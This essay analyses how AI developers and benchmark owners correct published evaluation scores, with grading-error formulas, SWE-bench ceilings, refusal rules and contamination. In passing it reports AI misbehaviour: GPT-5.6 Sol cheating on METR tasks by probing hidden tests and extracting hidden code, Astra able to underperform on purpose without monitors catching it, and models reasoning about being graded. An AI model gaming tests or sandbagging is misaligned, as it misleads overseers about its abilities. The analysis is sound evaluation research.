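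Anthropic later improved its detection and found cases it had missed. In February 2026, three of these cases lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%. On March 6, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The table includes results for a single agent and for a multi-agent system, in which one copy of the model divides the work among other copies.

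| Model and set-up | Old score | New score | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Reran them with the leaks blocked; 8 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked all 9 wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Reran them with the leaks blocked; 5 still correct |

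Readers can check these entries because Anthropic gave the old and new scores and the number of answers behind each change. At about 0.08 points per question, the first three score changes match the answer counts. In the fourth, Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent score fell by the equivalent of seven questions, but the changelog accounts for only six. The difference is trivial, but readers couldn't have noticed it if the entry had given only the new score.

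Anthropic used two rules for leaked answers. Marking them wrong assumes that the model would have failed without the leak, while rerunning the questions tests that assumption. In the reruns, the models answered 13 of the 22 questions correctly without the leaked pages. The single-agent scores are therefore probably a little too low, by at most 0.24 points for Opus 4.6 and 0.71 for Sonnet 4.6.

For the single-agent scores, Anthropic rechecked only the best configuration. The Opus 4.6 card also has a chart of how scores rise as the model gets more tokens to search with. Leaked answers could affect this chart, since a longer search offers more chances to find one, but the effect is probably small because the best configuration of Opus 4.6 had only three newly detected leaks. Comparisons with other companies are harder to correct because Anthropic can't inspect the transcripts behind scores that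 competitors measured, so its better detector lowers only the scores Anthropic can recheck.

The changelog calls the leaks "unintended solutions" without describing any of them, and refers readers to a blog post for details. A reader who has only the card can see how much the scores changed, but not where the answers appeared or whether the models searched for them. Whether they searched matters for safety as well as accuracy, because deliberately searching for a benchmark's answers is different behavior from coming across them by accident.

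Older copies of a card can also keep a wrong score in circulation. Anthropic's original Opus 4.6 file has its own web address and no changelog. Anthropic corrected the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 cards on the same day, but the Sonnet card still links to a February version of the Opus card that predates the BrowseComp correction. Keeping old versions online lets readers compare them, but each one needs a notice that a newer version exists.

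### Changes to the Astra card

OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card on September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after release. In the changelog, OpenAI attributes the revision to a "misconfiguration" in the earlier runs but doesn't explain what was misconfigured or list the old or new scores.

Readers can partly reconstruct the change from the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A September 5 copy of the post gives Astra a length-adjusted score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, and the revised card gives 64.7%. If the card originally matched the post, the correction raised the score by 1.3 points. The post has no score for the general HealthBench test, so readers can't use it to work out how much that score changed, even though that score is part of the evidence that the test is near its noise ceiling.

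OpenAI handled a change to its alignment tests better. It updated some of the tests on September 22, put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and added a note in the main text. Readers can see that a new result comes from a changed test rather than a changed model.

On September 9, OpenAI had also removed a chart that compared how often models reasoned in writing about how they would be graded or monitored. It said it did this "to reduce confusion" and added examples of the reasoning. It didn't say whether the chart's data were wrong, so readers who had cited the chart can't tell whether to withdraw the claim or only explain it better.

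### Changes to the Astra launch post

OpenAI's launch post changed several times within two days, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report based on archived copies of the page. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, then withdrew it. The company would not disclose the reason but said it had nothing to do with the scores. When OpenAI restored the post that afternoon, some of the scores were different.

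The table compares Forlini's figures with those in the copy from September 5.

| Score in the launch post | First version | Changed to | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a note |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
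| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The temporary hallucination rates made Astra look better relative to its predecessor, Sol, whose rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times in the changed one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra stayed at 97.6% while the scores of the two models listed beside it fell. Fable 5.1's score was 83% when Forlini's report came out on September 4, so the score appears to have had at least three values before it returned to the first.

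OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. This plausibly explains many of the changes. Some were also unfavorable to OpenAI, including the higher HealthBench Professional scores for Anthropic's models and the higher ExploitBench score for Sol, which narrowed Astra's lead.

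Noise of a few points doesn't easily explain Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points. But Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so the drop is about four problems, and that many could change between two runs of the same model. The explanation still leaves out which run OpenAI thought was better and why it restored the earlier number. Readers also never learned whether the 2% hallucination rate was a mistake or a real result under other conditions.

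Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. If a company runs a test several times and publishes the best result, the score will be too high even if each run was sound. Forlini didn't present evidence that OpenAI had done this with the changed scores, but OpenAI states in the post that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which is a disclosed form of the same selection. Reuel and Hardy also complained that the Astra card has barely any details on the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

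OpenAI gave two conflicting explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Fortune that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to the September 5 copy, it calls the 5.5% an artifact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using the model's maximum setting would not face, and gives 11.5% as the result with fewer limits. The choice affects the main comparison, because Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one. Still, this is the only changed score for which OpenAI put both numbers and a reason on the page, so readers can make the comparison with either figure.

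Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, harness and grading may all still be changing. He wanted it to become the norm for companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does a limited version of this in its system cards, and the same kind of changelog would have worked on the launch post.

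### Benchmark owners that publish versions

A developer's correction usually affects one or two models, but when a benchmark's owner fixes an error in it, every published score may need revising. A version number on the corrected benchmark lets readers see which scores are comparable.

Epoch AI warned readers a month before it changed its FrontierMath scores. On May 11, 2026, it posted a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after people had checked them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 12 update addressed errors in 42% of problems, more than the first estimate, and left 338 problems.

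The consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026) breaks this down into 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The total of 147 is 42% of the original 350, which matches Epoch's figure. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. A wrong reference answer makes a correct solution count as a failure, so fixing such errors should raise scores. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* (backlist), which reposts Epoch's announcements, supports this and reports that the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Epoch also preserved some comparisons by rescoring some older models on the new version.

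OpenAI labeled the benchmark "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" in its launch table for Astra, so readers can see that the score isn't comparable with results from before June. A version label doesn't help with changes like those to Fable 5.1's score, where the problems stayed the same and only the reported result changed.

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so the estimate can change even when the test results stay the same.

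In March, METR (2026) explained that it had fixed a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that limits how strongly a fitted curve responds to the data. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones, so the mistake had exaggerated recent progress as well as the scores of individual models. The reason may be that the strongest models succeed on most of the tasks. Their 50% point would then lie where METR has few tasks, and the estimate would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve. METR also published alternative ways of fitting the data to show how much the horizons depend on its assumptions.

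METR had changed the tasks themselves two months earlier. In version 1.1, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR still considered it a weakness that it had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

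METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side and links to the analysis code and raw data. Outsiders can therefore recalculate a horizon after a change, which they can't do with most scores in a system card. But the page doesn't list the March fix as a separate version, so readers need the date to tell whether a horizon labelled "1.1" includes it.

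The same model can get two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 without either being wrong. The benchmark tests whether a model can learn to act in unfamiliar environments. Forlini reported that the ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and at 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI reported 99.9% in its launch post and 98.6% in an earlier draft it had sent to journalists. It disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness, which changes two settings, but it didn't give the 63% score.

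The table in the post places Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and the footnote mentions OpenAI's harness only for Astra. If Opus 5 ran with the standard harness, Astra's 63% is the fairer score to compare, though Astra would still be well ahead. The puzzle version doesn't identify the harness, so ARC-AGI-3 scores should be reported with both.

### Why older models' scores differ between cards

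A model's score can also differ between two cards when neither contains a mistake. The developer may have tested a later version of the model or changed the evaluation. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare its new results with scores in earlier cards.

For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic added Hindi prompts and a category on high-yield explosives to its tests of harmful requests, so the new scores for older Claude models no longer match those in their own cards. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, Anthropic replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in part of the grader and rewrote the grading prompt. Occasionally, Anthropic simply corrects a score. The Opus 4.6 card changes Opus 4.5's score on the image test MMMU-Pro from 70.7% to 70.6%.

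Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from the other developers' publications or public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself. For its HealthBench Professional launch post, OpenAI ran the test on the Claude models with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and used answers from Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported Claude scores under the official settings instead of with Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

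These choices can change which model appears to be ahead. In July, Anthropic reported 68.8% for Opus 5 on DeepSWE and 72.7% for Sol. In September, OpenAI listed Opus 5 at 73.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, ahead of Sol, which was still at 72.7%. OpenAI added no footnote to explain Opus 5's higher score, which could come from a different version of the test, another harness or a higher effort setting.

### What a usable correction contains

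These cases suggest that a correction should state the old score, the new score, the cause of the error, the comparisons it affects, and the date of the correction. People who have quoted the old score can then recognise it and see whether the change is large enough to matter to them. The cause helps readers judge what else may be wrong, since a typing error affects one cell of a table while a faulty grader affects every model it scored. The list of affected comparisons shows which rankings and claims the developer has rechecked, and the date lets readers work out which version someone else was citing.

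| Correction | Old and new values | Cause | Affected comparisons | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Impossible Tasks | Both | Called an error, not explained | Table corrected, caption not | Given |
| Opus 4.5, ARC-AGI-1 | Neither listed | Explained | Chart replaced | Given |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | Both | Named; details in a blog post | States which set-ups Anthropic rechecked | Given |
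| Astra card, HealthBench | Neither listed | "Misconfiguration" | Identifies Astra only | Given |
| Astra launch post | Both for one score, in a footnote | Given for that score | Not listed | Not given |
| FrontierMath version 2 | New scores under a new version name | Errors in 42% of problems | Selected older models rescored | Given |
| METR's March fix | Size of the change, up to 20% | Explained | Says recent models changed most | Given |

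Among the system cards, the BrowseComp entries come closest to a complete correction, though the scores changed by less than one point. The labs did not give more detail for more important corrections. OpenAI gave less information about Astra's HealthBench scores, and Anthropic gave no numbers for the ARC-AGI-1 chart, whose original scores came from puzzles that overlapped with the training data.

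A full entry can be short. For the Impossible Tasks, Anthropic could have written on August 5, 2025, that the cheating rates with the longer prompt were 19% for Opus 4, not 5%, and 7% for Sonnet 4, not 10%. It could also have explained the error and withdrawn the claim that Opus 4 responded better to the prompt. Withdrawing that claim in writing would probably also have led someone to fix the caption.

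## What a retired score still tells a reader

A score from a flawed test is still useful if readers know whether the flaw raised or lowered it. They can often work out a minimum, a maximum or a range for the model's real success rate. The algebra is simple, but it needs facts about the grader that developers seldom publish.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

Suppose a model answers a share p of the tasks correctly. The grader rejects a share a of those correct answers and accepts a share c of the wrong ones. The observed pass rate, q, is then

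q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c

Here p(1 − a) is the share of tasks with correct answers that pass, and (1 − p)c is the share with wrong answers that pass. Solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − c) / (1 − a − c)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for evaluations graded by an AI model. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the corrected figure is right on average if the analyst knows a and c.

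Usually someone has to estimate those two rates by checking a sample of the grader's verdicts against answers of known quality. The sample can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses error rates measured on 164 pairs of items to correct a classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

Datacurve's check of SWE-bench Pro is a rare case in which estimates of both error rates are public. According to its AI judge, the benchmark's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when the benchmark came out. Correcting for both error rates gives (23.3 − 8.5) / (100 − 24 − 8.5), or 21.9%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. They cancel exactly when the true rate is 8.5 / (24 + 8.5), or about 26%. The published score is too high for weaker models below that rate and too low for stronger models above it.

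The formula converts the best score of July 2026, 80.3%, into an impossible true rate of 106%. With Datacurve's error rates, a perfect model would score 76%, because the grader would reject 24% of its correct answers. The rates therefore can't apply equally to every model. Datacurve measured them on 30 tasks, and its judge may have made mistakes. A model that remembers or finds the expected fix will also have fewer correct answers rejected than one that writes its own.

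The correction assumes that the error rates are constant across the whole set of items, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* notes. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an analyst can reuse those rates for another model only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on that model's answers. The result also becomes unstable, according to the same paper, when the grader barely separates right answers from wrong ones. If a and c were both 45%, the denominator would be 0.1, and a one-point change in the observed score would move the estimate by ten points.

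If a reader doesn't know how often the grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones, the score alone is compatible with any true success rate. A score of 80% could come from a perfect model whose grader rejects a fifth of correct answers, or from a model that solves nothing and a grader that accepts 80% of wrong answers. A reader who knows that the grader errs in only one direction can still bound the true rate. It is at least as high as the score if the grader never accepts a wrong answer, and at most as high if the grader never rejects a correct one.

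OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench tests don't supply a or c, because they count flawed tasks rather than misgraded answers, and a flawed task may still accept many correct solutions. Readers can still use these counts to estimate the highest score a model could fairly reach.

### SWE-bench Verified and its ceiling

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking, shows how labelling errors can set a ceiling on scores. The paper estimates from 197 clips that 97.1% of the labels are correct. A model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing some of the labelling errors. The best model reached 86.13%, so those errors did not limit its score.

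OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If a model can't pass any of these fairly, the highest fair score is 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, which is about 97% of that maximum. On that assumption, the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement, although the published score seemed to leave 19 points.

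The 97% is a best case, because it assumes that none of the model's passes came from flawed tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, so the assumption is doubtful. Each flawed task the model passed means one fewer pass among the sound tasks.

| Flawed tasks passed | Share of the 418 sound tasks passed at a score of 80.9% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% |
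| 31 | 89.4% |
| 82 | 77.2% |

The limits in the table hold however the passes were distributed, as long as the count of 82 is right. The middle row is only an illustration, because OpenAI didn't say whether all 31 tasks were among the 82, and the 80.9% may belong to another model.

The 59.4% flaw rate covers only the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, which are not a random sample. Applying it to all 500 tasks would wrongly imply 297 flawed tasks and a maximum score of 40.6%, about half of what the best model had already scored. Because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, their tests must accept at least some solutions. Those tests could still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones, so the 82 flawed tasks found among the 138 are a minimum for the whole benchmark.

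The same effect appears in image recognition, where researchers have built hard benchmarks from pictures that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) suggests that this selection also concentrates labelling errors. Between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images that the study's checks had flagged as mislabelled.

Aggarwal and Hu avoided this problem by having their AI judges check all 500 tasks, of which they flagged 117. The judges also make errors, so the correction formula applies to their audit too. They missed 11% of the overspecified tasks in the calibration set and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The corrected share is (23.4 − 4) / (100 − 11 − 4), or 22.8%, which is about 114 tasks. If all of these were impossible, the highest possible score would be 77.2%, which models had already passed by February. The flagged tasks must therefore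 be harder to pass than they should be, but not all impossible.

A model that scores above the ceiling must have passed some flawed tasks, and readers can use the ceiling to work out the minimum number. Claude Opus 5's 97.00% corresponds to 485 tasks. Even if it passed all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Readers can't tell from the score whether it passed those flawed tasks by skill or from memory.

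Anthropic checked whether memorisation explained Claude Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic found some signs of memorisation and filtered the results at a range of thresholds. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead on all three versions of SWE-bench at every threshold. This is good evidence that copied solutions don't explain the lead, but weaker evidence that memory didn't help on the flawed tasks, because a model can remember the name of a required parameter and write the rest of the code itself.

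Anthropic treated two other contaminated benchmarks differently. Its training data contained most of the questions in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, so Anthropic wrote 100 altered versions. Every model scored slightly higher on the altered questions, which suggests that memorisation did little to raise the original scores. Anthropic also found a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, an image test, in its training data. It couldn't easily create equivalent images, so it had no way to estimate how much the score was inflated and left it out.

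### SWE-bench Pro and the broken tasks that models passed

The best score on SWE-bench Pro exceeds the calculated ceiling. That score, 80.3% of 731 tasks, is 587 passes. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks judged broken. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, the minimum rises to 105.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because an incomplete solution can satisfy them, but there were too few such tests to explain all the passes. In the agent-assisted review, low coverage was the most common label for about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark). Even if the model passed all 30, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks whose main defect was a strict test or an underspecified or misleading prompt. With the engineers' figures, that minimum is 36.

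A model can pass a task that tests for a requirement missing from the prompt, even if it hasn't seen the tests. Neighbouring code may show how the project words its error messages or names its functions, and the model can meet the requirement by following those conventions. Other passes come from memory or from copying fixes, which some models had found in a project's commit history. A "broken" task is one whose result is unreliable, whether the model passes or fails.

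If 200 tasks were broken, the scores still show that the success rate on the other 531 rose by at least 40 points in eight months, however the passes on broken tasks were distributed. The rise is smallest if the best model of July 2026 passed every broken task and GPT-5 passed none. In that case, the best model passed 387 of the sound tasks, or 73%. GPT-5 passed about 170 tasks at launch, for a score of 23.3%, and those passes would be 32% of the sound tasks. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum rise is about 35 points.

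This calculation removes the effect of the broken tasks, but not of contamination or copying, which can also let a model pass sound tasks. It also depends on whether OpenAI's filter caught the defects.

Readers would not need such wide limits if developers published which tasks a model passed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. He wants it to include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Once an auditor had released the list of flawed tasks, developers could easily calculate that second score from results they already have.

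### Sampling error

Even a flawless benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks a model might face. The usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate q on n independent tasks is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). For 80.9% on 500 tasks, this is about 3.4 points either way, a range of 77.5% to 84.3%, which includes the 83.6% ceiling. The margin is about 2.9 points for 80.3% on 731 tasks, and about 10 points for 80% on 60 questions.

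Bad grading adds to this uncertainty. Correcting a score involves dividing by 1 − a − c, which increases the margin of error by the same factor. With Datacurve's rates, a margin of 2.9 points becomes 4.3, not counting uncertainty in the rates themselves. Adding more tasks reduces the sampling error but not the bias, because a grader that rejects a tenth of correct answers will do so however many tasks there are.

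The margin also overstates the uncertainty in some comparisons. When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose one model beats another by 15 tasks out of 500. If it passed 25 tasks that the other failed and failed 10 that the other passed, chance would be unlikely to produce the gap. If those figures were 75 and 60, chance could easily explain it. Both cases appear as the same three-point gap in a system card, and readers can't distinguish them without the results for each task.

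### The tacit-knowledge test

The uncertainty in Astra's result on OpenAI's 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge comes mainly from questions it declined or sidestepped, rather than from misgraded answers. It answered 38 correctly, left 16 effectively unanswered and got six wrong. The indicative threshold is 80%, or 48 correct answers, so the result depends on whether Astra could have answered at least ten of those 16 correctly.

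An evaluator can count refused questions as wrong, count them as correct, or leave them out of the total. OpenAI reports results for the first two methods. SecureBio, which ran its own biology tests on Astra, uses the third.

| Rule for the 16 questions | Score | Compared with the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60 (63.3%) | Below |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 (86.4%) | Above, but within sampling error |
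| Count them as correct | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | Above |

Leaving out the 16 questions Astra refused assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. This could overestimate or underestimate its score, because a model probably refuses the questions that look most dangerous, and these could be harder or easier than average. If Astra had guessed at random among the four choices for each question, it would have got about four of the 16 right, for a total of about 42 correct answers, which is still below the threshold.

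The test therefore can't show whether Astra has the knowledge. OpenAI counted the result as above the threshold and treated the model as High, which is the cautious choice. A better test would have used the version of Astra that OpenAI trained not to refuse, which OpenAI did use for several Critical-level tests.

The rule for refusals doesn't change whether Astra exceeds the threshold on OpenAI's other three tests for the High level, though those tests may have other faults. On the virology test, Astra scored 55.78% before the adjustment for refusals and 63.11% after it, both far above the 31% threshold. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored 48.44% before and 63.46% after, both above the 36.4% threshold. On ProtocolQA, it scored 41.36% before and 45.37% after, both below the 54% threshold.

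Refusal-adjusted scores are unsuitable for tracking progress over time because a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. In the Astra card, OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in the biology scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted score works as an upper limit for one model, but a newer model's higher score may only mean that it refuses more often.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

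METR (2026) had the same problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The measurement depends on whether the model succeeded at each task, which was often unclear because Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness.

METR defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

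| Rule for attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. None of the three rules for handling cheating is neutral. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for something other than the skill METR set out to measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the upper end of that range is more than five years of full-time work.

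The test also has few tasks that measure this level of ability. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so scoring a few of them differently can change the estimate a lot. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is still useful as a conservative estimate of what Sol could do, because METR's standard rule gives Sol no credit for any task where it cheated. Sampling error means the true value could still be as low as five hours, and the data can't supply a useful upper limit. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 11.3 hours as the reason for either conclusion.

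The cheating also shows how Sol behaved when a shortcut was available, regardless of how METR scored the attempts. But METR cautioned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Rankings, trend lines and forecasts

A flawed test can still rank models correctly. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers, a higher score means a higher true rate, as long as the two error rates, a and c, add up to less than 1. Grading errors then make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. With Datacurve's rates, a published gap of five points would correspond to a true gap of 7.4.

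Rankings become unreliable when a test's errors affect some models more than others. For example, in the τ²-bench airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level until Anthropic's corrections put Opus ten points ahead. Contamination also makes rankings unreliable if only one developer trained on the answers.

Flawed tasks are most misleading when scores are near the top of the scale. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared image-recognition models by how often the correct label was among their five best guesses. Removing the mislabelled images left the results unchanged, but on those images alone, correcting the labels changed the results drastically. Flawed tasks matter little while models still fail many sound ones, but once the leading models pass nearly all the sound tasks, the flawed ones account for much of the remaining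 difference between them.

A ranking that barely changes after an audit may still be wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, changed the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The new ranking of models had a Kendall's τ of 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical order. But the AI judges that proposed the corrections had missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in the set, so the audit corrected too little to change the ranking much.

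Flawed tasks limit how high a model can fairly score, which can make progress look slower than it is. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, which looked like a slowdown. But if the highest fair score was 83.6%, success on sound tasks rose from about 90% to 97%, and the failure rate on those tasks fell by more than two-thirds. A reader who didn't know about this limit could have concluded that models had stopped improving at coding, when they were close to solving all the sound tasks.

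Forecasts can magnify the problem, because many use the odds of success instead of the percentage. A model that passes 80.9% of all tasks has about four successes for each failure, but about 30 if its pass rate on sound tasks is 96.8%. Converting the score into a time horizon or projecting it forward with a logistic curve will therefore give very different results depending on the highest score the forecaster assumes is possible.

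A ceiling can also change what a forecasting question measures. A score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified requires passing 450 tasks, so a model must pass at least 32 of the 82 flawed ones. Someone who predicted when a model would reach 90% was partly predicting when models would guess or remember unstated requirements.

Lax tests distort trends in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified solutions, the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed human solutions already merged into the projects and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, the approval rate for AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

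The gap affects forecasts of both the level and the speed of progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automated tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. If every model's horizon were too long by the same factor of six, the growth rate would be unaffected, but forecasts of when models reach a given horizon would be early by about two and a half doubling times. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, though METR considered this result statistically weaker than the 24-point gap. If that difference is real, the error is larger for forecasts further ahead.

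The maintainers' verdicts are also an imperfect measure. METR points out that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so it doesn't treat the gap between the two scores as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. A forecast needs to specify whether it predicts how often a first attempt passes the tests, which the automated score measures, or how often it is ready to use, which the maintainers' score measures.

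The simplest check on an old forecast is to repeat it without the retired test. *How good is Mythos?* placed Claude Mythos Preview roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, with a warning about possible memorisation. On many other high-quality benchmarks, the average lead was a month or two. After OpenAI's audit, the shorter lead is safer to cite. Mythos Preview still appears somewhat ahead of the trend without SWE-bench Pro.

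### When a score that is too low is more dangerous

For safety, an error matters if it supports the conclusion the developer hopes to reach. In a test for hazardous capability, the developer's case depends on a low score, so the dangerous errors are those that lower it. They include graders that reject working solutions, refusals counted as failures, impossible tasks, and a harness too weak to bring out the model's ability. OpenAI says in the Astra card that its capability evaluations give only a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs might reveal more.

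A model could also score lower because it underperformed on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to do this, it could do so without being caught by the monitors. This doesn't show that Astra held back in its biology tests.

Contamination is less dangerous in these tests because it raises the score. OpenAI suspects that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is inflated, and a reader who trusted it would overestimate the model's skill and ask for stronger safeguards. That mistake has drawbacks, including needless restrictions on legitimate users and less attention to later warnings, but it doesn't hide a danger. A low score on a contaminated test is still informative, because the model failed even though it may have seen the answers.

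In a test of safe behaviour, the developer's case that the model is safe depends on a high score, so the dangerous errors are those that raise the score. A grader may miss harmful answers, the developer may have trained on similar prompts, or the model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Overly strict grading makes a model look less safe than it is, which may waste effort but doesn't give false reassurance.

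A reported misbehaviour rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI judges that monitor agents handling customers' transactions, and estimates that they catch about a fifth of the types of failure. If a judge catches one failure in five and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 1% suggests a true rate of about 5%. This correction doesn't help with a reported rate of 0%, because multiplying zero by five still gives zero. The paper concludes that readers can't put any limit on the true rate without independent data from people.

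Readers can use a retired score to limit the true failure rate if they know what share of failures the grader catches. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the detected failure rate is about 3/n. Dividing that by the share of failures the grader catches gives a limit on the true rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.3% with a perfect grader and 1.5% with one that catches a fifth of failures. These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. On September 9, OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card, saying that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

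A biased score is most useful when it supports a conclusion despite the bias. The table shows how this applies to the faults that most often discredit a test.

| Fault | Usual direction of bias | Inference that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests or underspecified prompts | Too low | The score is a minimum, if passes are genuine |
| Low-coverage tests | Too high | The score is a maximum, if failures are genuine |
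| Wrong reference answers | Too low for strong models | Rankings usually hold if every model loses points equally |
| Contamination or answers found online | Too high | A low score still suggests weakness; a high one needs confirmation on new tasks |
| Refusals on a capability test | Too low if counted as failures | The raw and adjusted scores give a range |
| Cheating | Depends on how the tester counts it | A range, plus evidence of how the model behaves |
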